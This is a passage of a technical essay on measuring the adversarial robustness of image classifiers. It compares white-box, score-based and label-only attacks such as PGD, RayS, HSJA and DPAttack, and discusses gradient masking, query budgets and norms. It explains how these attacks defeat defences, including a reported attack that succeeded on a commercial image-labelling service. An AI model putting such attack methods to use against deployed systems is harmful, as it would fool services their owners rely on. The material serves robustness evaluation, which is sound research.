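| PGD, 200 steps of 0.2, 10,000 starts | 5.0% | 4.1% | 88.0% |

Larger steps carry PGD over some of the small peaks in the loss, and more starting points give it more chances to begin near a high peak. The strongest attack lowered the logit-squeezing network's accuracy by about 66 percentage points and the adversarially trained network's by 7.

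On CIFAR-10, changing the PGD settings reversed the ranking of logit squeezing and adversarial training (AT). At a perturbation budget of 16/255, logit squeezing had 27.0% accuracy under the default attack and AT had 16.0%. With 400 larger steps and 100 starts, accuracy fell to 1.7% for logit squeezing and 6.7% for AT.

### The signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a model's gradients may be misleading an attack:

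- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness, and judged that seven of them relied on gradient masking. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking. The paper notes that the designers of adversarial training had already run all of its checks for masking, although an MNIST network trained this way does mask its gradients under L2 perturbations.

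A black-box attack can show that a white-box attack has overstated robustness, as happened with thermometer encoding. Combined with adversarial training, this defence kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack that its designers had built for it. Accuracy fell to 67% on adversarial examples transferred from an adversarially trained network without the encoding. The white-box attack had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 13% of the images.

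The transfer attack revealed the fault but underestimated it. Athalye and colleagues then replaced the jumps in the encoding with ramps when computing gradients (the BPDA technique, which later worked on MeanSparse), and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50% at the same budget. The encoding had therefore made the network less robust, but even under the transfer attack the network would have ranked above one trained without the encoding.

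A gradient attack can overstate robustness even when it beats a gradient-free one. On the logit-squeezing network, accuracy was 70.6% under PGD with default settings and 54.1% under SPSA, a sign that PGD was overstating robustness. An evaluator who had started with the larger steps would have measured 39.0% under PGD and missed that sign, though the network's true robust accuracy was at most 5.0%. Comparing two attacks shows only which is stronger, and here both greatly overstated robustness.

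### Losses that share a blind spot

Chen and Gu extend this argument to attacks that use no gradients, which can still have the same weakness as PGD if they optimise the same surrogate loss, as SignHunter does. Replacing a white-box attack with a score-based one therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check.

They illustrate the problem with two perturbed images that give the correct class the same probability. Suppose there are ten classes and neither image fools the model yet:

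| | Correct class | Runner-up | Each other class | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.0275 | 0.92 |
| Image B | 0.40 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.92 |

Image A would be misclassified if slightly more than 0.01 of probability shifted from the correct class to the runner-up, while image B would need a shift of about 0.17. Cross-entropy depends only on the correct class's probability, so an attack that maximises it does not favour A for being closer to misclassification. Over many steps, the attack may use its budget to lower the correct class's probability while the lost probability spreads thinly over the nine wrong classes.

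The margin loss does distinguish these two images, because it compares the correct class with the runner-up. Chen and Gu say that similar cases can be constructed for it, but they don't give one. A possible example has three classes, the first of which is correct. Raw scores of (3, 2, 1.9) and (3, 2, −5) both have a margin of 1. At the first point, both wrong classes are close behind the correct one, so a further step could succeed by raising either, whereas only one is close enough at the second point.

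RayS instead keeps only candidate images on the decision boundary and ranks them by their distance from the original, with closer ones better. The attacker wants this distance to be small, so the ranking needs no surrogate. Chen and Gu point out that all hard-label attacks share this criterion, and they claim only that it partly explains why RayS exposed weaknesses in the three newer defences.

Even with a better way to compare candidate directions, an attack may never try the best one. Suppose an image has four values, and the boundary is 0.05 away in the direction (1, 1, 1, 1), 0.02 away in the direction (−1, 1, −1, 1), and more than 0.05 away in every other direction. Starting from (1, 1, 1, 1), RayS tries flipping all four signs, then the first two, then the last two, then each sign alone. None of these flips shortens the distance. RayS never flips the first and third signs together,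 so it stops at 0.05, and the evaluator wrongly counts the image as robust at a budget of 0.031.

More queries would not help in that example, so a flat curve is weak evidence that a search has found all the adversarial examples that exist. RayS had also levelled off on the three newer defences, but AutoAttack found many more adversarial examples. The query limit matters more on larger images, because RayS may run out of queries before its blocks become small enough to follow the boundary.

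*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) presents its method as unaffected by gradient masking, but the method still optimises a surrogate loss. On the Adversarial Interpolation network, it did no better than the white-box attack with the same margin loss. Under the black-box rule, a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is a sign of masking. Square gave that sign on this network only when compared with cross-entropy PGD, whereas RayS gave a very clear sign.

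### TRADES runs that mask their gradients

The defences so far either added something unusual to the network or changed how it was trained. In October 2024, Li, Liang and colleagues reported that plain TRADES can end up with the same fault, depending on chance. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3 and compared accuracy under ten steps of PGD with accuracy under AutoAttack. Two runs of one recipe, which differed only in the random seed, came out like this:

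| | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 24.4% | 20.3% | 4.1 points |
| Seed B | 28.7% | 10.4% | 18.3 points |

Seed B has the highest accuracy under PGD, but under AutoAttack it is only about half as robust as seed A. Researchers often train several networks, or save one network at several stages, and keep the one with the highest PGD accuracy. With runs like these, they would keep seed B, the network with masked gradients.

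At the study's default settings, 7 of 10 runs appeared more robust than they were. With β = 6 and a batch size of 256 (the number of images in each weight update), none of 10 did. If the settings made no difference, a split this uneven would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. Ten good runs do not show that a recipe is safe, because one that fails a quarter of the time would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time. Li, Liang and colleagues associate this failure with small β, small batches and large learning rates, and they saw it more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes.

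Their main diagnostic is the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. It measures how much the loss could still rise within the budget, if the surface continued in a straight line from the point where the attack stopped. For an original image x, a perturbed image x′ and the gradient G of the attack's loss at x′,

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x')=\epsilon\,\|G\|_1-\langle x'-x,\;G\rangle$$

where $\|G\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the gradient's components. Suppose there are two pixel values, ε = 0.1 and G = (3, −1). If the attack stopped at a perturbation of (0.1, −0.1), the FOSC is 0.1 × 4 − (0.3 + 0.1) = 0, since both values have already moved as far as they can in the direction the gradient indicates. If it stopped at (0.1, 0.1), the FOSC is 0.4 − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2. The second value is at the wrong end of its interval, and moving it across would gain about 0.2.

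A high FOSC after several PGD steps suggests that the loss surface curves so sharply that each gradient is no longer accurate by the next step. FOSC would not detect saturation, because a zero gradient makes both of its terms zero. A low FOSC is therefore consistent with either a search that has converged or a gradient that was zero from the start.

Li, Liang and colleagues conclude that the cause is gradient masking, and *Auto-ART* summarises their account as masking that the training settings activate. This is plausible because the stability penalty in the TRADES loss depends on the perturbation that the training attack finds. The network can lower the penalty by becoming more stable throughout the perturbation budget, or by developing a loss surface on which ten steps of PGD find only weak perturbations.

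Some unstable runs recovered on their own later in training, which led Li, Liang and colleagues to propose a remedy. They monitor the FOSC during training and, when it exceeds a threshold, add Gaussian noise to the input images. They also suggest choosing more stable settings, or retraining if the gap between PGD and AutoAttack is large.

*Auto-ART* still describes the diagnosis of masking as evolving. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found no masking in the AT and TRADES networks it tested, and PGD, AutoAttack and its own guided attack gave equivalent results. This doesn't contradict the later study, because some runs of a method can be sound while others fail. The TRADES network that Chen and Gu attacked also looks sound, since RayS did no better on it than the white-box attacks.

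The unstable TRADES runs were exposed by Square, an attack that uses class scores. The study is therefore good evidence for testing without gradients, but it gives no evidence for testing with labels alone. Nobody appears to have published a hard-label attack on those networks, so whether RayS would also expose them is unknown.

### Whether better white-box attacks would be enough

Supporters of white-box evaluation can accept all of this and answer that a better gradient attack finds the same faults with less computation. *Imbalanced Gradients*, by Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020, a different group from the one behind Prior-OPT), makes this argument in the most detail for the defences that RayS exposed. An attacker can increase the margin loss by raising the highest incorrect-class score or by lowering the correct-class score. When the gradients of these two terms point in opposite directions,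 the larger gradient determines the attack's direction, even if following the other would have led to an adversarial example.

An example with a single input value shows how this happens. The attacker may move the value by up to 2 in either direction. At the start, the correct class scores 3 and the wrong class scores 1.

- To the right, the correct score falls by 3 per unit but levels off at 1.5 after half a unit. The wrong score falls by 1 per unit.
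- To the left, the wrong score climbs by 1 per unit and reaches 3 at the edge of the budget. The correct score rises a little at first, then falls to 2.

At the starting point, moving right lowers the correct class's score faster than the wrong class's. This increases the margin loss, so PGD moves right. It gets stuck half a unit away, where the correct class still leads 1.5 to 0.5. The adversarial example is at the left edge, and an attack that raised the wrong class's score would have found it.

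Their attack, Margin Decomposition (MD), spends its first 20 steps on one part of the loss alone and the next 80 on the full margin. It alternates between the two parts from one restart to the next, and begins with very large steps. They ran it on the full set of CIFAR-10 test images at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | AT | TRADES | SENSE | FS | Interp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45.32% | 54.98% | 60.61% | 69.35% | 73.05% |
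| Margin loss, each wrong class in turn | 44.67% | 52.61% | 48.40% | 43.37% | 66.30% |
| MD | 44.70% | 52.74% | 39.91% | 42.16% | 45.07% |
| MD, each wrong class in turn | 44.49% | 52.51% | 34.87% | 36.72% | 37.54% |

Plain MD already gives the three newer defences slightly lower scores than RayS's 42.5%, 44.5% and 46.9%, and the version that targets each class goes 8 to 9 points lower. It also ranks all five networks in the same order as RayS. AT and TRADES barely change between the rows, except that TRADES drops about two points after PGD.

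The targeted version uses about 1,000 gradient steps per image. If one step takes as much computation as three ordinary queries, the total equals about 3,000 queries, while RayS needed about 10,000 iterations to level off. For these networks, the white-box attack was stronger and took less computation.

Ma and colleagues suspect that label smoothing is a common cause of gradient masking. The technique moves some of the label's probability from the correct class to the others, and both Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation use it. Adding it to adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but slightly lowered accuracy under MD, from 44.70% to 44.54%. An undefended network with label smoothing scored 10.86% under PGD and still 0% under MD. *Guidance Through Surrogate* disputes that smoothing causes masking in adversarially trained networks, and reports only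 a small loss of robustness, from 52.8% to 51.9% for TRADES. But without such masking, it is hard to explain why the gain of almost six points on Ma and colleagues' networks disappears under MD, which is also a gradient attack.

They also say that the usual checks for obfuscated gradients cannot detect imbalanced gradients. This seems too strong. One of those checks is whether a black-box attack beats white-box attacks, and RayS beat every white-box attack in Chen and Gu's experiment on these same three defences. The claim is closer to true when Square is the black-box attack.

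White-box attacks lowered the accuracy of several other defences further than black-box attacks did. BPDA cut the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 30%, while transfer attacks cut it only to 67%. Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give an image and its adversarial version similar scores. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced its accuracy to 0.6% with a targeted white-box attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* repairs the attack objective itself with BETA, which maximises the margin for each wrong class separately and keeps the best result. BETA's estimates are almost identical to AutoAttack's.

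The claim that white-box attacks are cheaper doesn't hold everywhere. Reducing logit squeezing to 5.0% took 10,000 starts of 200 steps, or up to two million gradient steps per image, and Mosbach and colleagues first had to search for good step sizes. (SPSA was no bargain either, at 8,192 samples in each of its 200 steps.)

The larger difficulty is choosing the right white-box attack. Targeting each wrong class with the ordinary margin loss is sensible and takes a fair amount of computation. In the table above, this attack reduced Feature Scattering to 43.37%, roughly what RayS found, but it left Adversarial Interpolation at 66.30%, almost 20 points above RayS. An evaluator who had stopped there would have ranked Adversarial Interpolation first of the five. RayS has no loss function or step size to choose, and it exposed much more of that network's weakness.

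AutoAttack partly guards against overstating robustness, because one of its four attacks, Square, uses no gradients. Square did the most to expose k-Winners-Take-All and also revealed the unstable TRADES runs, so a version of AutoAttack with only white-box attacks would have overstated the robustness of both. The case for hard-label attacks in particular is weaker, because AutoAttack and MD found everything that RayS found on the three newer defences and more, and a score-based attack was enough to reveal the unstable runs in the TRADES study.

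The same problem arises with newer defences. Diffusion-based purification runs each image through a generative model before classifying it, and *Auto-ART* cites work by Kassis and colleagues showing that evaluators had been computing the gradients through that model incorrectly. Their tool, DiffBreak, computes them correctly, which makes a proper white-box attack possible. Such an error can make a gradient attack fail without any sign that something is wrong. An attack that only queries the model does not depend on those gradients, but the randomness in purification can disrupt it too. Bisection assumes that an image always gets the same label, and near the boundary the label may change from one query to the next.

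## The case for measuring label-only attackers separately

Both views so far treat a label-only attack as another way to estimate a model's true robust accuracy. A third view is about what an attacker can do in practice. If a service returns only a label, the model's owner may care less about whether an adversarial example exists than about whether anyone can find it within the service's query limit.

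Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, say that industrial systems and commercial services deliberately withhold class scores, because of data-privacy rules and the limited resources of mobile devices. For such systems the useful quantity depends on two budgets. Let R(ε, Q) be the accuracy that a model keeps against the best possible label-only attack with perturbation budget ε and Q queries per image. Then

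$$R(\epsilon)\;\le\;R(\epsilon,Q)\;\le\;M(\epsilon,Q)$$

where R(ε) is the true robust accuracy and M(ε, Q) is the accuracy measured with one particular attack. The first two views count the whole gap between M(ε, Q) and R(ε) as measurement error. On the third view, the difference between R(ε, Q) and R(ε) is real protection, because no attacker with that access and that many queries can remove it. Only the rest is error. But nobody can compute R(ε, Q) either, so an evaluator still has to ask how good the attack was.

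### Robustness gain

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, argue that AT protects much better against white-box attackers than against label-only ones. They measure this with the robustness gain, the ratio of the L2 perturbations needed to fool an adversarially trained network and a regular one:

$$\eta=\frac{\ell_2^{\text{robust}}}{\ell_2^{\text{regular}}}$$

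Both networks were ResNet-50s for ImageNet. The white-box attack was DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. At each step it treats the network as linear, so the correct class's lead m over another class falls at a constant rate given by the gradient w. The shortest step that removes the lead is then m·w/‖w‖². For example, a lead of 3 and a gradient of (3, 4) give a step of (0.36, 0.48), which has length 0.6. Because the network is not linear, DeepFool recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats.

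On 1,000 images, DeepFool needed an L2 perturbation of 0.209 for the regular network and 3.618 for the adversarially trained one, which is about 17 times as large. Rahmati and colleagues then ran three label-only attacks, HSJA, GeoDA and Boundary Attack, on 300 images that both networks classified correctly. This ratio was generally lower under the label-only attacks, and it rose with the number of queries.

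However, the adversarially trained network still needed the larger perturbation at every query budget, so the order of the two networks never changed. A low gain can also come from an unfinished search. Suppose that a label-only attack stops at the same excess distance beyond the nearest boundary point on both networks, and take DeepFool's distances as the true ones:

| Excess distance | Regular | AT | Gain |
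|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 3.618 | 17.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.309 | 3.718 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 1.209 | 4.618 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 10.209 | 13.618 | 1.3 |

The attacker has to go 3.4 units farther to fool the AT network than the regular one in every row. The ratio falls only because a poor search makes the regular network look robust too. This still matters to the owner of a label-only service, because AT lowers clean accuracy and adds little protection if attackers with few queries cannot fool the regular network.

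*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar but larger comparison in L-infinity, with 15 attacks on eight CIFAR-10 networks, including an undefended ResNet-56, AT and TRADES. The table gives the median size of the smallest perturbation each attack found. BIM is a white-box attack very similar to PGD, while NES and 𝒩Attack are score-based and had up to 20,000 queries per image.

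| Attack | Undefended | AT | TRADES | Gain, AT | Gain, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, white-box | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.037 | 15 | 18.5 |
| 𝒩Attack | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.037 | 15 | 18.5 |
| NES | 0.004 | 0.048 | 0.055 | 12 | 14 |
| BIM, transferred | 0.049 | 0.055 | 0.069 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The larger gains are rough, because a median reported as 0.002 could be anything from 0.0015 to 0.0025. Even so, 𝒩Attack reached the same distances as the white-box attack without using gradients. Hiding the gradients therefore does not by itself reduce the gain if the attacker has scores and enough queries.

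The transferred attack made no queries while it searched, and its gain was close to 1. At a budget of 8/255, it left the undefended network with 70.3% accuracy and AT with 70.2%. The choice of surrogate partly explains why these accuracies are so close. Dong and colleagues used TRADES to build the perturbations for both networks, and perturbations built on an ordinary surrogate would probably have fooled the undefended network more often.

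### Flat decision boundaries

Rahmati and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the lower gain. They cite earlier studies which found that adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the images and flattens it. Most label-only attacks estimate the boundary's normal at their current point and use it to choose their next step. On a flat boundary the normal is the same everywhere, so an estimate from one point holds at the others.

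The more curved the boundary, the more its normal turns over a given distance. On a circular boundary of radius r, moving a distance s along the boundary turns the normal by s/r radians. If the attacker's boundary point is 1 unit along the boundary from the point nearest the input, the normal is off by 29 degrees when r = 2 but by only 3 degrees when r = 20.

Comparing GeoDA with HSJA supports this explanation. On the regular network, the two attacks needed almost the same L2 perturbation for a given number of queries. On the adversarially trained network, GeoDA needed a much smaller perturbation than HSJA. GeoDA assumes a flat boundary when it computes its step, so it should benefit more than HSJA when the boundary is flatter. This is better evidence than the falling gain, because an equally unfinished search on both networks would not favour one attack over the other.

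DeepFool's iteration counts support the same conclusion. It needed fewer iterations on the adversarially trained network (median 2, maximum 4) than on the regular one (median 4, maximum 15), although it had to move inputs about 17 times as far on the former. Flatness therefore helps white-box attackers too, at least by saving them computation.

A label-only attack can still be weak against AT despite the flatter boundary. In Chen and Gu's L-infinity experiment, HSJA was far weaker against AT than PGD was. The boundary distances that Dong and colleagues measured may explain why. On the undefended network the typical distance is 0.002, so an attack with a budget of 0.031 can overshoot by 0.02 and still succeed. On AT the typical distance is 0.030, so an overshoot of 0.002 is enough to fail. An attack therefore needs a much more precise search to break an adversarially trained network within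 the usual budget, even if the flatter boundary makes each step more accurate.

### How the query budget changes the order

A limit on queries can also change which defence ranks first. Suppose that two models each face the same 100 images at a budget of 8/255:

- Model A classifies 88 images correctly. Its boundary is 6/255 away from 40 of them and 12/255 from the other 48.
- Model B classifies 84 correctly. Its boundary is 2/255 away from 28 of them and 12/255 from the other 56.

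In a hypothetical example, the attack overshoots every decision boundary by 10/255 after 100 queries, 4/255 after 1,000 and 1/255 after 10,000. It succeeds on an image when the distance from the image to the boundary plus the overshoot is at most 8/255.

| Queries | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 48% | 56% |

A perfect white-box attack would give robust accuracies of 48% for A and 56% for B, and so rank B first. But if the service cuts every user off after 1,000 queries and no attack searches faster than this one, the service's owner is much better off with A. B has fewer vulnerable images, but they are so close to the decision boundary that a crude search finds their adversarial examples, while finding A's requires a precise search.

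For this reason, Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget, with the number of queries or iterations fixed, and against the number of queries or iterations, with the perturbation budget fixed. In their example, two defences fall to zero accuracy, one after 10 iterations and the other after 100. The second is more resistant to the attack, although both have the same worst-case score.

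Their results for AT and TRADES show how the gap between the two depends on the strength of the attack. The table gives accuracy on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Attack | AT | TRADES | Lead of TRADES (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 84.9% | −2.4 |
| DIM, transferred | 70.0% | 70.5% | 0.5 |
| NES, scores | 65.5% | 66.7% | 1.2 |
| SPSA, scores | 61.1% | 64.9% | 3.8 |
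| 𝒩Attack, scores | 48.6% | 55.8% | 7.2 |
| BIM, white-box | 48.3% | 56.8% | 8.5 |

TRADES's lead over AT grows as the attack gets stronger. AT has higher clean accuracy, so its curve of accuracy against queries starts above that of TRADES. If TRADES finishes ahead, the curves must have crossed, and a test that stops before the crossing ranks AT first. In Chen and Gu's experiments, AT was still ahead under HSJA and Sign-OPT at their limit of 40,000 queries, while TRADES was ahead under RayS.

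Under white-box attacks, the curves of accuracy against perturbation budget cross twice. AT leads at a budget of zero, TRADES leads at 8/255 and 0.05, and AT leads again at 0.15. A budget of 0.15 is almost five times the one used to train the two networks, so the second crossing is weak evidence of how they compare against the attacks they were trained to resist.

For label-only attackers, Dong and colleagues ran Boundary Attack and the Evolutionary attack, which uses an evolution strategy to make a similar boundary search more efficient. Both were L2 attacks. The results are plotted as curves, and those against the number of queries used a perturbation budget of 1.0. Dong and colleagues write that the defences behaved much as they did under score-based attacks. They single out random self-ensemble (RSE), rather than AT or TRADES, as resistant to both attacks.

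RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions. It kept 79.7% accuracy under NES, 13 points more than TRADES, but only 23.5% under white-box BIM adapted to average out the randomness, 33 points less than TRADES. According to Dong and colleagues, RSE resists NES because its random predictions make the estimated search directions unreliable.

The three views differ most on randomised defences like RSE. A supporter of white-box ranking would put RSE far below TRADES, and RobustBench leaves such models out. An owner who keeps the model's weights private might reply that the randomness slows down the attackers who can reach the model. But most of the protection RSE showed against NES came from the weakness of that attack. With the same access and the same limit of 20,000 queries, 𝒩Attack reduced RSE to 48.6% and TRADES to 55.8%.

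### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

Attackers saw only labels in the NeurIPS 2018 contest that a TRADES entry won, so the contest was closer to this threat model than a white-box benchmark is. It scored each defence against the five best attacks, which made it harder to win by defeating only one search method. The score still depends on the number of queries allowed, because more queries can shorten the distances an attack has found but not lengthen them.

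Zhang and colleagues describe the challenge's score as a mean distance, while Dong and colleagues cite the challenge as their source for using the median. The choice can change which model ranks higher. If one model's distances on four images are 1, 1, 1 and 9 and another's are all 2, the first ranks higher by the mean (3 against 2) and the second ranks higher by the median (2 against 1).

The win is good evidence that a TRADES network can hold up against label-only attackers who are trying to beat it. It is weaker evidence that TRADES beats AT, because different teams trained the competing entries and the margin over the runner-up also reflects their other choices.

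### Searches in fewer dimensions

Much better label-only attacks have appeared since the contest and the 2019 benchmark. Two papers from 2026 speed up the search by restricting it to certain directions.

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same linear approximation as DeepFool. Under this approximation, the shortest perturbation combines the gradients of two class scores, so it lies in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. For a network that recognises 200 bird species, that is at most 200 dimensions, although each image has many thousands of values.

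That space belongs to a single image, however, and it shifts as the image changes. An attacker who can't compute the target's gradients needs one space that works for all images, and the theory doesn't show that it exists. The attack builds an approximate one:

1. Take a public network, the reference model, and up to 9,000 images that need not resemble the target's training data.
2. Compute the reference model's gradients on these images, and use an explanation method to mark the parts that matter most to its decisions.
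3. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on the gradients and their marked parts.
4. Run HSJA as usual, but draw each random direction in the compressed space and expand it to a full image with the autoencoder's decoder.

The formula for the accuracy of an estimated direction shows when this should help. With q random directions in a space of k dimensions, the expected cosine with the true gradient becomes approximately

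$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi k}}$$

where c is the cosine between the true gradient and the part of it that lies inside the space. Take q = 200, an image with 150,528 values and k = 9,024. If the space contained the whole gradient, the cosine would rise from 0.03 to 0.12. A randomly chosen space of that size has c of about √(9,024/150,528) = 0.24, which cancels the gain exactly. Reducing the number of dimensions therefore helps only if the space fits the gradient better than chance.

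The experiments support this. A 9,024-dimensional space found by principal component analysis, a linear method, did about as well as unrestricted HSJA, and the autoencoder did clearly better. The autoencoder also helped when it was trained on different kinds of images from the network under attack. On an undefended network trained from scratch to recognise birds, HSJA reached a median L2 distance of 1.81. An autoencoder trained on general photographs (ImageNet) reduced this to about 0.6, and even one trained on pictures of faces reduced it to about 0.76.

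DPAttack, from the other 2026 paper, needs no reference model. Like RayS, it searches only directions made of +1s and −1s, but it bases its first direction on the image. It divides the image into small squares, measures how much each spatial frequency varies from square to square, and draws random noise with the same mix of frequencies. It then uses the signs of this noise as the starting direction. On an undefended ImageNet network, the average distance to the boundary was 0.078 along such a direction, compared with 0.518 along the direction of all +1s from which RayS starts.

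DPAttack then flips the signs of whole runs, which are stretches of neighbouring values that share a sign in the starting direction. RayS cuts the image into equal blocks, and a block may contain values that should move in opposite directions. If flipping one half of a block would gain 3 and flipping the other half would lose 2, flipping the whole block gains only 1. The 150,528 values in an ImageNet image form roughly 6,000 to 20,000 runs, depending on the size of the squares.

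### Whether better search closes the gap to white-box scores

Liu, Shi and colleagues tested low-rank HSJA on four defended networks, with 100 correctly classified images for each. They ran both attacks until they had nearly converged. The ranges cover four explanation methods:

| Network | Budget | Accuracy, HSJA | Accuracy, low-rank HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, ResNet-50 | L2, 2 | 74% | 24–26% |
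| Defensive distillation, ResNet-50 | L2, 2 | 57% | 23–28% |
| AT, ResNet-18 | L-infinity, 4/255 | 58% | 46–47% |
| AT, WideResNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 76% | 57–60% |

Defensive distillation is an old defence that trains a second network on the class probabilities of a first, and other attacks had already broken it. TRADES leads distillation by 17 points (about 2.6 standard errors) under ordinary HSJA, but the two are level under low-rank HSJA, where distillation has the larger median distance (1.02 to 1.16, against 0.88 to 0.92 for TRADES). Liu, Shi and colleagues write that TRADES gives the stronger protection, but only their results with ordinary HSJA support this.

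This network is a doubtful example of TRADES, though. They trained it themselves on bird photographs, with a budget of 5. A network that had learned to resist perturbations of that size would not usually fail at 0.9, so either the training largely failed or the two figures use different scales. An undefended ResNet-50 on the same dataset had a median distance of 2.64 under HSJA, so the robustness gain from TRADES was only 1.1. The drop from 74% to about 25% shows how far HSJA can overstate a network's robustness, but it is poor evidence about TRADES in general.

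On the adversarially trained ResNet-18, ordinary HSJA succeeded on 42% of images and low-rank HSJA on 53–54%. As a rough white-box comparison, AutoAttack succeeded on 50.5% at the same budget in Djilani and colleagues' ImageNet tests of an adversarially trained ResNet-18, possibly the same released network. With only 100 images, the standard error is about 5 points, so these results do not show that low-rank HSJA is stronger than AutoAttack. They suggest that a label-only attack with a good reference model and enough queries can close most of the gap with white-box attacks, as RayS had nearly done on AT and TRADES for CIFAR-10.

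Low-rank HSJA uses the reference model, and Prior-OPT uses its surrogates. DPAttack uses neither, and it made less progress against adversarial training. The table gives success rates on 200 ImageNet images at an L-infinity budget of 0.05, with DPAttack using the fixed square size that worked best.

| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50, 50 queries | Undefended ResNet-50, 1,000 queries | AT WideResNet-50, 1,000 queries |
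|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 6.0% | 20.5% | 10.5% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 89.5% | 44.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| DPAttack | 51.5% | 95.5% | 50.5% |

On the undefended network, DPAttack leads ADBA by 29 points after 50 queries, which is more than six standard errors. On the adversarially trained network, its lead is never more than 5.5 points, about one standard error. The size of the perturbation matters much more there than the choice between these two attacks. Raising the perturbation budget from 0.03 to 0.10 increased DPAttack's success rate from 28% to 87%.

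On a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, RayS succeeded on 20.5% of images within 1,000 queries, ADBA on 20.0% and DPAttack on 22.5%. All three could be near the best rate possible with 1,000 queries. But each attack works by flipping groups of signs, so they could also share a weakness that a different search would avoid.

The starting direction alone can greatly change an attack's success rate. With 500 queries, ADBA's search succeeded against the adversarially trained WideResNet-50 45.0% of the time when it started from a row of +1s, and 16.5% when it started from Gaussian noise. An evaluator who started only from noise would have greatly overstated that network's resistance to a label-only attacker with 500 queries.

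A ranking tied to a query budget can also go out of date. On an undefended bird classifier, ordinary HSJA needed about 10,000 queries per image to reduce accuracy to 66%, while low-rank HSJA needed fewer than 1,000. An owner who had set a limit of 1,000 queries based on the older attack would have lost most of the expected protection, even though the model had not changed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tried DPAttack on Google's commercial image-labelling service with a perturbation budget of 0.05. It succeeded on every test image with a median of 21 queries, while ADBA succeeded on 53%. The researchers defend label-only tests as the most practical kind, but describe reliance on hidden scores as "security through obscurity".

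## How the choice of norm changes the result

Dong and colleagues ran their label-only attacks in L2, although the AT and TRADES networks they attacked had been trained only on L-infinity perturbations. Changing the norm can reorder defences either because one defence is weaker in the new norm or because the attack searches badly in it.

### Converting between norms

For any perturbation δ of d values,

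$$\|\delta\|_\infty\;\le\;\|\delta\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The L2 norm of δ equals its L-infinity norm when δ changes a single value, and is √d times as large when δ changes every value by the same amount. For a CIFAR-10 image √d is 55.4, so a corner of the L-infinity ball of radius 0.031 lies 1.72 from the original image in L2, well outside the usual budget of 0.5.

Less extreme perturbations can also fit one budget and exceed the other. Changing 1,000 values by 0.031 each gives an L2 length of 0.98. If 50 values change by 0.07 each, the L2 length is just 0.495, but each change is more than twice the L-infinity limit.

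A guarantee in one norm carries over to the other only for much smaller perturbations. If a network resists every L-infinity perturbation up to 0.031, it also resists every L2 perturbation up to 0.031, which is a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget. If it resists every L2 perturbation up to 0.5, it also resists every L-infinity perturbation up to 0.5/55.4 = 0.009, or about 2.3/255.

Which budget is more dangerous for an image depends on how many values the network relies on. Suppose that the boundary is flat, that the correct class leads by m, and that the lead falls at the rate w_i as the attacker changes value i. The distances to the boundary are then

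$$D_2=\frac{m}{\|w\|_2},\qquad D_\infty=\frac{m}{\|w\|_1}$$

where $\|w\|_1$, the L1 norm, adds up the absolute values. If the network relies equally on k values and ignores the rest, the L2 distance is √k times the L-infinity distance. The two budgets differ by a factor of 0.5/0.031 = 16.1, so they are equally dangerous when k is about 260. With fewer values than that, the L2 attacker has the advantage, and with more, the L-infinity attacker does.

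### A task on which no classifier resists both

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, analyse a simple task in which resisting perturbations bounded in one norm rules out resisting those bounded in another. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals the label most of the time, say 95%. Each weak feature equals η times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

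One classifier uses only the sign of the strong feature. Another uses the sign of the sum of the weak features. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, that sum averages 300 with a standard deviation of 100 for an input labelled +1, so the second classifier is wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

- An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.06 can lower every weak feature by 0.06. This lowers the sum by 600, to an average of −300, but hardly changes the strong feature.
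- An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1. The same budget lowers the sum by only 2.
- An L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can also reverse the strong feature. Spread over the weak features, this budget lowers the sum by 2 × √10,000 = 200, to an average of 100.

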